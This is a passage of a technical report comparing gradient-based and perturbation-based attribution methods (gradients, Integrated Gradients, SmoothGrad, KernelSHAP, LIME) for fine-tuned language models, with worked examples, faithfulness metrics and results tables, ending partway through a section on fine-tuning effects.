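# Reliability of gradient-based attribution methods in fine-tuned language models

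## How do gradient-based and perturbation-based methods explain a prediction?

An attribution method scores each part of a trained model's input by how much it contributed to a given prediction. For a language model, the parts are words or pieces of words. If a model labels the review "a dull, lifeless film" as negative, a reader would expect "dull" and "lifeless" to score high and "a" to score near zero. If they don't, either the model has learned an odd rule or the scores are wrong. Most methods belong to one of two families. Gradient-based methods compute the scores from derivatives of the output with respect to the input. Perturbation-based methods remove or replace words and record how the output changes.

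The scores also depend on how long the model was trained. In *Attribution Methods for Explaining Transformers*, Bartička (2023) trained the language model BERT on film reviews for one to five passes through the data. Most of the gradient-based scores agreed less with human judgements as training went on, while those from KernelSHAP, a perturbation-based method, changed little. Interpreting this result requires knowing what each method computes.

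### The model and its training

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that it learned for that token during training. In BERT-base, the 110-million-parameter version of BERT, the list has 768 numbers. The word "dull" can't change by a tiny amount, but each number in its embedding can, so the model's output has a derivative with respect to each number, and gradient-based attribution methods for text use these derivatives.

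BERT is a transformer, a stack of layers (twelve in BERT-base) that represents each token as a list of numbers and uses a mechanism called attention to update each list with information from the others. For classification, BERT puts an extra token at the front of every input, and a small final layer turns that token's list into a probability for each class.

Training comes in two stages. In pretraining, BERT's developers picked about 15% of the tokens in a large body of text, hid most of them, and trained the model to fill them in. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on data for a particular task. For the main sentiment experiments, Bartička fine-tuned BERT models on 61,647 labelled sentences and phrases from film reviews for three epochs, or full passes through the training set. BERT-base then classified 93.9% of the test sentences correctly. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a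 model's parameters at one point during training.

Training for more epochs does not always help. Training lowers the loss, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the correct labels. After a while, the loss on the training data may keep falling while the loss on held-out data, which the model never trains on, starts to rise. This is called overfitting, and it happens when the model fits peculiarities of its training examples that do not carry over to new ones. Bartička reports overfitting in all the sentiment models.

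People want attributions mainly for diagnosis. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, say that explanations can be used to detect shortcuts, where a model relies on accidents of its data, and then to improve the model. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, trained a network to sort questions by the type of answer wanted. The attributions showed sensible triggers, such as "how many" for a number, but also showed that the name "charles" counted as evidence for a yes/no question. They warn that a strange score is hard to interpret because either the model or the attribution method could be at fault. Researchers measure the quality of an attribution in several ways, which do not all test the same thing.

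### Methods that use derivatives

In this section, x₁, …, xₛ are the embeddings of the s tokens in an input, and f(x) is the output being explained, usually the score or probability of the class that the model chose. A generative model picks its next token from a vocabulary of thousands, so *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) instead explains why the model predicts one token rather than another.

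The simplest method is the gradient itself:

gᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

One forward pass computes the network's output, and one backward pass computes the derivatives of that output with respect to the embeddings. These derivatives measure how much a tiny change in each input number would change the output. An image has one derivative per pixel and colour channel, but text has a vector of 768 derivatives per token, so someone has to choose how to turn each vector into a single score.

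Bartička takes the signed mean of the gradient's entries. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh take a norm, either the sum of absolute values (L1) or the square root of the sum of squares (L2). A token with gradient (3, −3) has a mean of 0, an L1 norm of 6 and an L2 norm of about 4.2, so it would count as irrelevant under the mean but important under either norm. Results reported for "gradients" in two studies may therefore come from different methods. The mean keeps a sign, but the sign refers to raising all 768 numbers equally, a direction with no obvious meaning in embedding space. The L2 norm is easier to interpret because it is the fastest rate at which the output can change as the embedding moves, but it cannot separate words that support the prediction from words that count against it.

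Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the embedding, entry by entry, and adds up the products:

scoreᵢ = gᵢ · xᵢ

The mean and the sum rank tokens identically here, since they differ only by a factor of 768. Multiplying the gradient by the input is motivated by linear models. If f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient with respect to x₁ is w₁, and multiplying it by x₁ gives w₁x₁, the natural contribution of x₁. For a nonlinear model, the product is an approximation. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an early paper on a related method, DeepLIFT, describes it as a first-order Taylor estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero.

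 That makes zero the method's implicit baseline input, the uninformative input that stands for the absence of a word.

Multiplying by the input lowers the scores of inputs with small values. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that if black pixels have the value 0, a black ball will never be highlighted, even when the classifier correctly recognises it. In text, tokens whose embeddings have small norms similarly get low scores. This may be helpful, because Sundararajan and colleagues say training tends to leave unimportant words with small norms, but it means that part of the score reflects the embedding table rather than the sentence.

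SmoothGrad deals with a different weakness. Smilkov and colleagues moved an image by an amount too small for a person to see and plotted the derivatives along the way. The classification stayed correct throughout, yet the derivatives swung sharply. Their remedy is to average the gradient over noisy copies of the input:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σ g(x + noise), with noise drawn from a normal distribution N(0, σ²)

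SmoothGrad's user picks the number of noisy copies, n, and the noise level, σ divided by the range of the input values. On images, Smilkov and colleagues judged by eye that 10–20% noise looked best and that more than 50 copies added little. They conjecture that noisy maps are linked to fluctuating derivatives. Their settings do not transfer to text unchanged. With 15% noise on BERT-base, Bartička found that plain SmoothGrad gave its top score to the word people rated most important in 5.8% of sentences, compared with 5.6% for random scores; 5% noise worked better. SmoothGrad × input multiplies the averaged gradient by the original embedding.

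Averaging close to the input cannot help with saturation, where the output hardly changes with the input and gradients are close to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with a function of one variable, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although x is the only thing that could have raised the output. Their method, Integrated Gradients, collects gradients along the whole straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

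IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the integral is ½. Multiplying it by the distance from the baseline, 2, gives x a score of 1, the full change in output. This illustrates completeness, the property that the attributions sum to f(x) − f(x′), the output on the input minus the output on the baseline.

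In practice, the integral is approximated by an average over m points, or steps, on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 steps enough for most of their networks and used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation model. Completeness means the scores should sum to the difference in output, so if the sum is off by more than about 5%, more steps are needed. Bartička ran 20, 50 and 100 steps. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh ran five, well below the recommended range.

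Integrated Gradients also requires a choice of baseline. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend embeddings of all zeros. They concede that no real token has such an embedding, but defend the choice on the grounds that unimportant words have embeddings with small norms. They also argued that Integrated Gradients is the only method that meets a short list of reasonable requirements. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later work found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and prove four replacements. One of them combines completeness with linearity, symmetric monotonicity and a "dummy" axiom, which assigns a score of zero to any input that does not affect the function's output. These theorems narrow the choice of formula, but they do not guarantee that the model behaves sensibly on the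 inputs along the path from a zero vector to a sentence.

### Gradients combined with attention

Attention weights alone explain a prediction poorly. They record how much each token draws on every other, but a token can receive a lot of attention without mattering to the final class, as the review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) points out. In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) correct the weights with two further signals.

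The first is relevance. The method gives the class under study a relevance of 1 and passes this amount backward through the network, dividing it at each layer among the inputs to that layer in proportion to their contributions, so that the total stays the same. Chefer and colleagues had to add a normalisation step, because the matrix products in attention do not preserve the total and the skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, can produce enormous scores that cancel. The second signal is the gradient of the class output with respect to each attention weight. In every transformer block b the method multiplies gradient and relevance entry by entry, keeps only the positive products, averages over the parallel attention units (the "heads"), and adds an identity matrix I for the skip connection:

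Ā⁽ᵇ⁾ = I + mean over heads of (∇A⁽ᵇ⁾ ⊙ R⁽ᵇ⁾)⁺

Multiplying these matrices across all blocks gives a table of token-to-token influence. The row for the classification token holds the scores.

Because this method discards negative products, it cannot show that a word counted against the prediction. It also needs custom code for each architecture. Bartička used the original implementation, which covered BERT but neither of the two other model types in the thesis. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh classify such methods as decomposition-based rather than gradient-based. The method takes derivatives with respect to attention weights rather than embeddings, so it is best regarded as related to gradient-based methods.

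### Methods that change the input

Occlusion, which some authors call erasure, removes one token at a time and takes the drop in output as that token's score:

scoreᵢ = f(x) − f(x without token i)

A perturbation-based method can remove a token by deleting it, setting its embedding to zero, or replacing it with a neutral token. The method needs no derivatives or access to the model's internals. However, the model has to process sentences that nobody would write, and Chefer and colleagues doubt that there is a clearly correct way to perturb discrete tokens.

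KernelSHAP removes many tokens at once, in many combinations. It estimates Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, where the problem is to divide a payoff fairly among players who earned it together. Here the players are tokens and the payoff is the model's output. Let f(S) be the output when only the tokens in the set S are present. The Shapley value of token i, in an input of M tokens, is

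φᵢ = Σ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! · (f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)), summed over all sets S that leave out i

Equivalently, if the tokens are added one at a time, the Shapley value of token i is the average change in the output when it is added, taken over all possible orders. Computing this exactly requires the output for every subset of tokens. Sentences in Bartička's film-review data average 24 tokens, and a sentence of that length has 2²⁴ subsets, or nearly 17 million.

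Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that a regression recovers the same values. KernelSHAP draws random masks z, lists of ones and zeros that mark each token as present or absent. It builds the corresponding inputs, with a substitute such as BERT's mask token in each empty place, and runs the model on all of them. Then it fits a linear function φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_M z_M to the outputs, and the fitted coefficients are the attributions. The fit weights each mask by

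π(z) = (M − 1) / (C(M, |z|) · |z| · (M − |z|))

where |z| is the number of tokens present and C(M, |z|) the number of masks with that many. With 24 tokens, a mask that leaves a single token has a weight of about 0.04, and a mask that leaves twelve has a weight some 700,000 times smaller, though there are 2.7 million masks of the latter kind. For the empty and the full mask the weight is infinite. This forces the function to match the model exactly at those two points, so the scores again sum to the difference between the output on the input and on the baseline.

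The regression coefficients are the exact Shapley values for the chosen substitute token if the regression includes every possible mask, and estimates if it includes only a sample. Bartička used 100, 200 and 500 masks, and 500 is about 0.003% of the possible masks for a 24-token sentence. The Czech news articles in the same thesis average 292 tokens, so 200 masks give the regression fewer equations than unknowns. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh classify KernelSHAP separately, as a surrogate method, because it fits a simpler model to the original. This report treats it as perturbation-based because it uses only the original model's output on altered inputs.

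### What the methods cost

Most of the computing time goes into passes through the network. The table gives the number of passes for a 24-token sentence with the settings of Bartička's main experiments. The thesis does not include occlusion, so its count comes from the method's definition, which requires one pass per token and one for the intact sentence.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
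|---|---|---|
| Gradient; gradient × input | 1 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad; SmoothGrad × input | 20–100 | 20–100 |
| Integrated Gradients | about 20–100 | about 20–100 |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | 1 | 2 |
| Occlusion | 25 | 0 |
| KernelSHAP | 100–500 | 0 |

Gradient-based methods need less compute than perturbation-based methods only at the extremes of the table. On a short sentence, occlusion takes less compute than Integrated Gradients with 50 steps. On a 292-token article, occlusion needs 293 forward passes, while the number of steps for Integrated Gradients depends on how sharply the output curves along the path and not directly on text length.

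### Two words that each suffice

For a linear model, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and Shapley values all give token i the score wᵢxᵢ if they all use a baseline of zero. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, prove more general conditions under which gradient-based methods coincide or approximate one another. The methods start to give different scores when the effect of one word on the model's output depends on other words.

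Take a review with two words of praise, either of which is enough for a positive verdict. Let a and b be 1 when the respective word is present and 0 when it is absent, and let the output be

f(a, b) = a + b − ab

Then f(0, 0) = 0, and f(1, 0) = f(0, 1) = f(1, 1) = 1. The input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0).

The derivative with respect to a is 1 − b, which is 0 at the input. By symmetry, the derivative with respect to b is also 0, so gradient × input gives both words a score of 0. SmoothGrad has the same problem because noise moves b slightly above or below 1, which makes the derivative slightly negative or positive, and the average tends to 0.

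Occlusion, a perturbation-based method, removes the first word and computes f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) = 1 − 1 = 0. The second word also scores 0. The plain gradient gives the same scores, so neither method attributes the positive prediction to anything in the review.

Integrated Gradients follows the path (α, α) from the baseline to the input. Along that path, the derivative with respect to a is 1 − α, which integrates to ½ as α goes from 0 to 1. Each word gets a score of ½, and the two scores add up to the output of 1.

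The Shapley value averages a word's contribution over the two orders in which the words can be added. Adding the first word raises the output from 0 to 1 if the second is absent and changes nothing if it is already present, so its Shapley value is ½. KernelSHAP's regression gives the same result. The two masks with one word present have equal weight, so the fit minimises (1 − φ₁)² + (1 − φ₂)² subject to φ₁ + φ₂ = 1. The solution is φ₁ = φ₂ = ½.

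*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) makes the same point with a small network that saturates once its two inputs add up to more than 1. Gradients and one-at-a-time perturbations both return zero in this example. So whether a method is gradient-based or perturbation-based does not by itself determine whether it errs. Gradient × input and occlusion both fail because they examine each word only while the other stays fully in place. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values succeed because they also cover cases in which the other word is partly or wholly missing. A score of zero is wrong only as an account of where the verdict came from, since it correctly shows that deleting that one word would not change the verdict.

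The methods do not always pair up in this way. Sundararajan and colleagues consider f = min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), where the output is 1. Integrated Gradients and gradient × input both give all the credit to x₁, the smaller input, which sets the output. The two perturbation-based methods disagree with each other. Shapley values give each input ½, while occlusion gives each a score of 1, twice the output in total, because removing either input brings the minimum down to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues write that, between the Integrated Gradients and Shapley results, "it seems somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

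## How can one tell whether an explanation is good?

When two attribution methods score the same words differently, choosing between them requires a standard independent of both. Human judgement can test an attribution's plausibility, which is how well it matches the words people mark as important. It cannot test faithfulness, which is how well the attribution matches what the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complain that researchers often conflate the two. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that is convincing but wrong.

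In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) cite earlier findings that BERT classifiers trained on IMDb reviews largely ignore the rest of the text when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". Suppose a review reads "a dull, lifeless film, 3 out of 10". If the model relied on the rating, an attribution that ranks "dull" and "lifeless" highest is plausible to a reader but unfaithful. Bastings and colleagues also trained models on reviews into which they had inserted a meaningless token, "#0" or "#1", that determined the label. For these models, an attribution that ranks "#0" above every real word is faithful but implausible, since nobody asked to mark the important words would choose "#0".

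Stability is how little attributions change between checkpoints, training runs or near-identical inputs. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, using stability to test faithfulness relies on the assumption that a model gives similar outputs for similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar. On that assumption, attributions that differ widely between near-identical inputs with the same output cannot all be faithful. Stable attributions can also be unfaithful, since a method that always gave its top score to the first word would be perfectly stable. Two training runs can also produce models that work differently, and their attributions should then differ.

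No test shows a model's reasoning directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because the available proxies rest on different assumptions and their results can vary across tasks and models.

### Overlap with human labels

The simplest test of plausibility compares two rankings of the words in a sentence. Let a be the attributions, t the human ratings, and top(k, ·) the set of the k highest-scored words. Then

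top-k overlap = |top(k, a) ∩ top(k, t)| / k

If people rate "dull", "lifeless" and "film" highest and the method's top three are "dull", "a" and "lifeless", the top-3 overlap is 2/3. Bartička averages this overlap over the test sentences. The ratings come from a dataset in which people rated words and phrases from film reviews between 0 (negative) and 1 (positive). Bartička subtracts 0.5 from each rating and flips the sign if the whole sentence is negative, so a high number always means support for the verdict.

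The word ratings do not account for context. In "not a good film", the word "good" keeps its positive rating and counts as evidence against the correct verdict, even though "not" matters only in combination with it. Bartička accepts this as a simplification. The thesis also scores only correct predictions with a probability of at least 0.6, so that the model's mistakes do not lower the attribution method's score. This is reasonable for a comparison with human labels, but it leaves out the errors a developer would most want to understand.

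Chance also affects overlap scores. On BERT-base, random scores give a top-1 overlap of 0.056 and a top-5 overlap of 0.329. KernelSHAP with 200 masks and padding tokens as substitutes reaches 0.373 and 0.448, which is almost seven times chance for the top word but only about 1.4 times chance for the top five. A small difference in top-5 overlap may therefore mean more than it seems to.

People also disagree with one another. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) collects seven datasets in which annotators marked the evidence for each answer. On the six for which it reports agreement, Cohen's κ ranges from 0.62 to 0.85, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Even with better annotation, overlap between an explanation and the marked evidence would not test faithfulness, because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, people who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness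 would not need the explanation.

### Deleting the important words

ERASER also contains two tests that work without human labels. Take the set r of highest-scored tokens, and let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to the class it predicted for x:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Suppose a model assigns a 95% probability to a review being negative. The probability drops to 60% without the words "dull" and "lifeless", and to 90% with only those two words. Comprehensiveness is the first drop, 0.35, and sufficiency is the second, 0.05. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. DeYoung and colleagues compute both scores with the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens and average the results. Researchers call this average the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC).

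The table gives their results on film reviews for a classifier that combines BERT with a recurrent network. Like KernelSHAP, LIME is a perturbation-based method that fits a linear function to the model's outputs on randomly masked inputs, but it weights those inputs differently. The agreement column measures how well the scores rank human-marked words above the rest.

| Scores | Agreement with people (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
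|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

If random scores are excluded, ranking the methods by agreement with people gives exactly the reverse of ranking them by comprehensiveness. This does not hold for every dataset, since LIME came first on both measures for two of the others.

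LIME has a built-in advantage on comprehensiveness because it picks words by masking words and observing the output, which is nearly what comprehensiveness measures. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, note the objection that deletion metrics are themselves attribution methods, so a good score may show only that two methods are similar. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, searched directly for the sets of tokens with the best scores. Trying random sets, typically with a budget of 1,000 passes through the model, beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons.

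### When the shortened text is unlike any training text

A review with half its words missing is an out-of-distribution input, meaning it is unlike the model's training data. The usual worry is that nobody can tell whether the model's confidence fell because the text lost information or because it became unfamiliar. Hase and colleagues instead ask what determines the model's output on such a text, since with a single trained model, the deletion plainly caused the drop.

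Suppose someone fine-tunes BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, then explains a prediction by replacing the word with BERT's mask token. The fine-tuning data never contained that token, so fine-tuning did not teach the model what to output for it. The output depends largely on the model's random initial weights and training settings, and so does any explanation or test score calculated from it. A deletion test may then measure how fragile the model is on unusual text, when the user wanted to know what it had learned from the data.

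Hase and colleagues tested how much the method of deleting tokens affects accuracy. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, from ten random seeds on each of two datasets, then removed 20, 50 or 80% of the tokens at random in five ways. Accuracy fell least when they substituted the mask token or hid the removed tokens from the attention mechanism. On film-review sentences, setting the embeddings to zero lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10 points more than substituting the mask token did.

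To remedy this, they add to each training batch a copy of every text with 50 to 95% of its tokens removed and the label unchanged, so that shortened texts are no longer new to the model. Accuracy on intact texts fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, while accuracy on shortened texts rose by up to 22.9 points.

The deletion scores also changed. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 82 to 75 points, while Integrated Gradients' rose from 34 to 43. LIME stayed ahead of Integrated Gradients on both metrics on all five datasets in the main comparison, but by a smaller margin than before. Some of a perturbation-based method's lead in ordinary deletion tests may therefore come from how models react to damaged text. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the extra training produces a different model that may also process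 intact text differently.

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) avoided that ambiguity by setting a network's weights by hand. Their image classifier counts pixels of certain colours, so they know which pixels matter. They ranked attribution methods by how well they matched those pixels, then by deletion and insertion tests. An insertion test adds the highest-scored pixels first and tracks the output. The first ranking had a correlation of 0.61 with the deletion ranking and 0.42 with the insertion ranking. When they made the network respond erratically to unfamiliar colours, as a trained network might, the correlations dropped to 0.47 and 0.02. Even the original correlations are well below 1, though no one has shown that the figures would be similar for language models.

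### Controlling how much text remains

Rewriting a text fluently, as Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh do, is one way around the problem. Another is to perturb more gently. Two earlier metrics, Soft-NC and Soft-NS, scale the attributions to lie between 0 and 1 and treat each score sᵢ as the probability of keeping token i. If a token loses the draw, its embedding becomes zero. Let Δ be the Hellinger distance between the model's next-token probabilities on the original and on the altered text, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Then

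Soft-NS = max(0, Δ₀ − Δ_keep) / Δ₀

Soft-NC = Δ_remove / Δ₀

Here Δ₀ is the distance when every embedding is zero. Token i stays with probability sᵢ for Δ_keep and with probability 1 − sᵢ for Δ_remove. Soft-NS corresponds to sufficiency and Soft-NC to comprehensiveness, but higher is better for both.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that Soft-NS favors methods whose scores are high on average. Such methods keep more of the text, which improves their Soft-NS whether or not they have found the right words. On IMDb reviews with Llama, a decoder-only model (one that generates text one token at a time), random scores kept 80 words on average and Integrated Gradients kept 18. Random scores got the better Soft-NS, 0.132 against 0.089.

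The correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average keeping probability equals a target π:

(1/m) · Σ sᵢ^α = π, for a text of m tokens

For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.09 average 0.45. Setting α = ½ turns them into 0.9 and 0.3, which average the desired π = 0.6, without changing their order. Huang and Chan compute the resulting metrics, π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC, for π from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random draws for each value, and report the area under the curve.

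Huang and Chan tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three classification and two text-generation datasets. The table shows the averages for Llama, along with deletion and insertion results for the classification datasets. The deletion and insertion tests measure how often the predicted class flips. Value Zeroing and ReAGent are perturbation-based methods. Value Zeroing blanks out a token's representation inside the model, and ReAGent replaces words with alternatives from a second language model. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's method, combines gradients with attention.

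| Method | π-Soft-NS (higher is better) | π-Soft-NC (higher is better) | Deletion (higher is better) | Insertion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.500 | 0.878 | 0.246 | 0.152 |
| Gradient × input | 0.504 | 0.878 | 0.265 | 0.144 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.504 | 0.864 | 0.245 | 0.153 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.505 | 0.887 | 0.266 | 0.142 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.919 | 0.269 | 0.175 |
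| Attention | 0.493 | 0.768 | 0.276 | 0.152 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.495 | 0.766 | 0.286 | 0.150 |
| ReAGent | 0.459 | 0.761 | 0.237 | 0.212 |
| Random | 0.427 | 0.779 | 0.231 | 0.213 |

Value Zeroing ranks first in the deletion test but falls below random scores on π-Soft-NC. Grad-ELLM ranks first on π-Soft-NC but third from last on π-Soft-NS, where the gradient-based methods score almost the same.

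The π-Soft-NC averages also depend heavily on one dataset. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about a passage, the values run from about 1.6 to 2.4, while on the other four datasets none exceeds 0.82. The metric can exceed 1 because a partly blanked text sometimes shifts the output more than a wholly blank one. Without BoolQ, Value Zeroing would rise to first with an average of 0.568, and Grad-ELLM would drop to fourth with 0.550. Grad-ELLM also had some advantage because Huang and Chan chose the number of layers it uses separately for each dataset and model, according to what performed best.

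On Mistral, the plain gradient and gradient × input score slightly below random on π-Soft-NC. For Llama on film-review sentences, most methods beat random scores only when π exceeds about one half. It is hard to name a best method from these results. The metrics correct a real bias, but they still set embeddings to zero, which was among the more damaging kinds of deletion for BERT. The models are also instruction-tuned, meaning they were trained to follow instructions in general and not for these particular tasks, so the results apply only indirectly to fine-tuned classifiers.

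### Planting a shortcut

Bastings and colleagues instead arrange the training data so that they know which tokens matter. They copy some texts from a real dataset, insert special tokens into the copies at random positions, and label each copy according to those tokens. Adding the copies gives the dataset 20% more texts. They then train one model on the enlarged dataset and another of the same kind on the original data only.

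Next comes a check that the first model learned the shortcut. On a test set in which every text contains planted tokens, BERT models trained on the enlarged data were at least 99.7% accurate, while those trained on the original data scored 50%, which is chance. Nothing but the planted tokens could have told the models the answer. The attribution method then ranks the tokens, and its score is the average over texts of

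precision@k = |top(k, a) ∩ planted tokens| / k

where k is the number of planted tokens that make up the shortcut. This has the same form as top-k overlap, with known important tokens in place of human ratings.

There were three kinds of shortcut. In the simplest, a single token gives the label. In the "token in context" version, that token counts only if another special token is also present. In the "ordered pair" version, both tokens appear and their order decides. These are the results for BERT on film-review sentences:

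| Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients, mask baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 masked copies | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The best method, which takes the L2 norm of the gradient, and one of the worst, which takes the mean, start from the same derivatives and differ only in how they reduce 768 numbers to one. Bartička used the mean, so some of the weakness of plain gradients in that thesis may come from the averaging. The L2 norm also did best on longer reviews and a dataset of toxic comments, where its precision never fell below 0.87. On an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, its precision was only about 0.5 for two-token shortcuts,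 while gradient × input found the single-token shortcut every time.

A planted token that settles the label alone is easier to find than the diffuse evidence in an ordinary review, so high precision on planted tokens does not guarantee faithful scores elsewhere. A model can also reach high accuracy without using every planted clue. Zhang and colleagues trained an image classifier that reached 100% accuracy while ignoring the objects in the centre of the picture, which were half of what they had planted. In the token-in-context test, a model that ignored the second token would still correctly label every text in a test set where all the texts contain planted tokens. Bastings and colleagues discourage this by scattering single special tokens through the ordinary training texts, where these tokens do not predict the label.

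### Comparing checkpoints of one model

Comparing attribution quality across fine-tuning is harder than comparing methods on a fixed model, because the scale of a deletion score depends on the model. In the earlier example, where either of two words of praise is enough, deleting one word leaves the output at 1 and deleting both lowers it to 0, so the average drop over the two steps is 0.5 regardless of order. If the model instead needs both words, the output falls to 0 after the first deletion and stays there, so the average drop is 1. A perfect attribution therefore scores half as much on the first model as on the second.

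Edin and colleagues show that this also happens with linear models, where the true contributions are known. A perfect attribution has a comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a model with weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 on its four inputs, and 0.90 for one with weights of 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Among real classifiers tested on short reviews, the highest attainable score was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. If further fine-tuning makes a model rely on fewer words, or on different combinations of them, comprehensiveness can rise or fall even though the attributions remain equally faithful.

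Their solution is to search for the lowest and highest scores that any ordering of the tokens could get on the given model and text, and to rescale:

normalised score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The search takes about a minute for a 100-token text on BERT and ten minutes for 512 tokens. Rescaling often changed which model scored highest, but it mostly preserved the order of methods within a model. Raw deletion scores can therefore rank methods at a single checkpoint, although the out-of-distribution problem still applies. They cannot show whether a method has become less faithful between epochs.

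Top-k overlap uses the same scale and human ratings at every checkpoint, though the set of sentences may shift a little because a new checkpoint gets different ones right. A fall between two checkpoints shows that the attributions have moved away from people's choices. The method may have become less faithful, or the model may have come to rely on something people would not pick. Planted shortcuts could help distinguish these two causes, because the accuracy check shows whether the model still uses the planted tokens. Bastings and colleagues report one checkpoint from one run for each model, but the same check and precision score would work on a checkpoint saved after every epoch.

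## What happens to explanations as fine-tuning goes on?

Initial fine-tuning on a task generally seems to bring gradient-based explanations closer to the words that people mark as important. In the one experiment that measured their quality as a model overfitted, they moved away from those words again, while KernelSHAP's scores barely changed. Different researchers measured the two effects on different models and data, and nobody has followed one model through both.

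### From no task training to some

In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three general-purpose chat models (Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B) for ten epochs on three tasks. In e-SNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In FEVER, it judges whether a piece of evidence supports or refutes a claim. In MedicalBios, it picks one of five medical occupations for the subject of a short biography. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them.

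All three datasets include the words that people marked as the reason for the correct label. Fayyaz and colleagues attributed that same label to the input words and kept the highest-scored ones, as many as people had marked. They report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Since the two sets have the same size, this comes to the same thing as top-k overlap with a different k for each text. These are the scores for gradient × input before and after fine-tuning:

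| Model | e-SNLI | FEVER | MedicalBios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.405 → 0.427 | 0.364 → 0.392 | 0.401 → 0.454 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.354 → 0.464 | 0.310 → 0.381 | 0.378 → 0.354 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.446 → 0.492 | 0.353 → 0.363 | 0.456 → 0.467 |
| Random words | 0.265 | 0.339 | 0.220 |

Eight of the nine scores went up, and the plain gradient's scores rose and fell in the same cases. On FEVER, Llama-2's score started below the score for random words and ended above it.

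Much of the gain probably comes from the models learning the task. Before fine-tuning, their accuracy on e-SNLI was 31% to 38%, about chance for three labels, and the two Llama models answered "entailment" more than 80% of the time. When the correct label was "contradiction", the attribution explained an answer the model usually would not have given. After fine-tuning, gradient × input on Llama-2 picked out words such as "dog" and "cat" in a pair of contradictory sentences, although the training data contained labels but no marked words.

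Starting accuracy does not explain all of the changes in overlap. On MedicalBios, where all three models started at 83% to 90% accuracy, Llama-2's overlap fell, but Mistral's rose by more than it did on e-SNLI. People marked words in only 100 of the biographies, so a change of 0.02 or 0.03 there may be noise.

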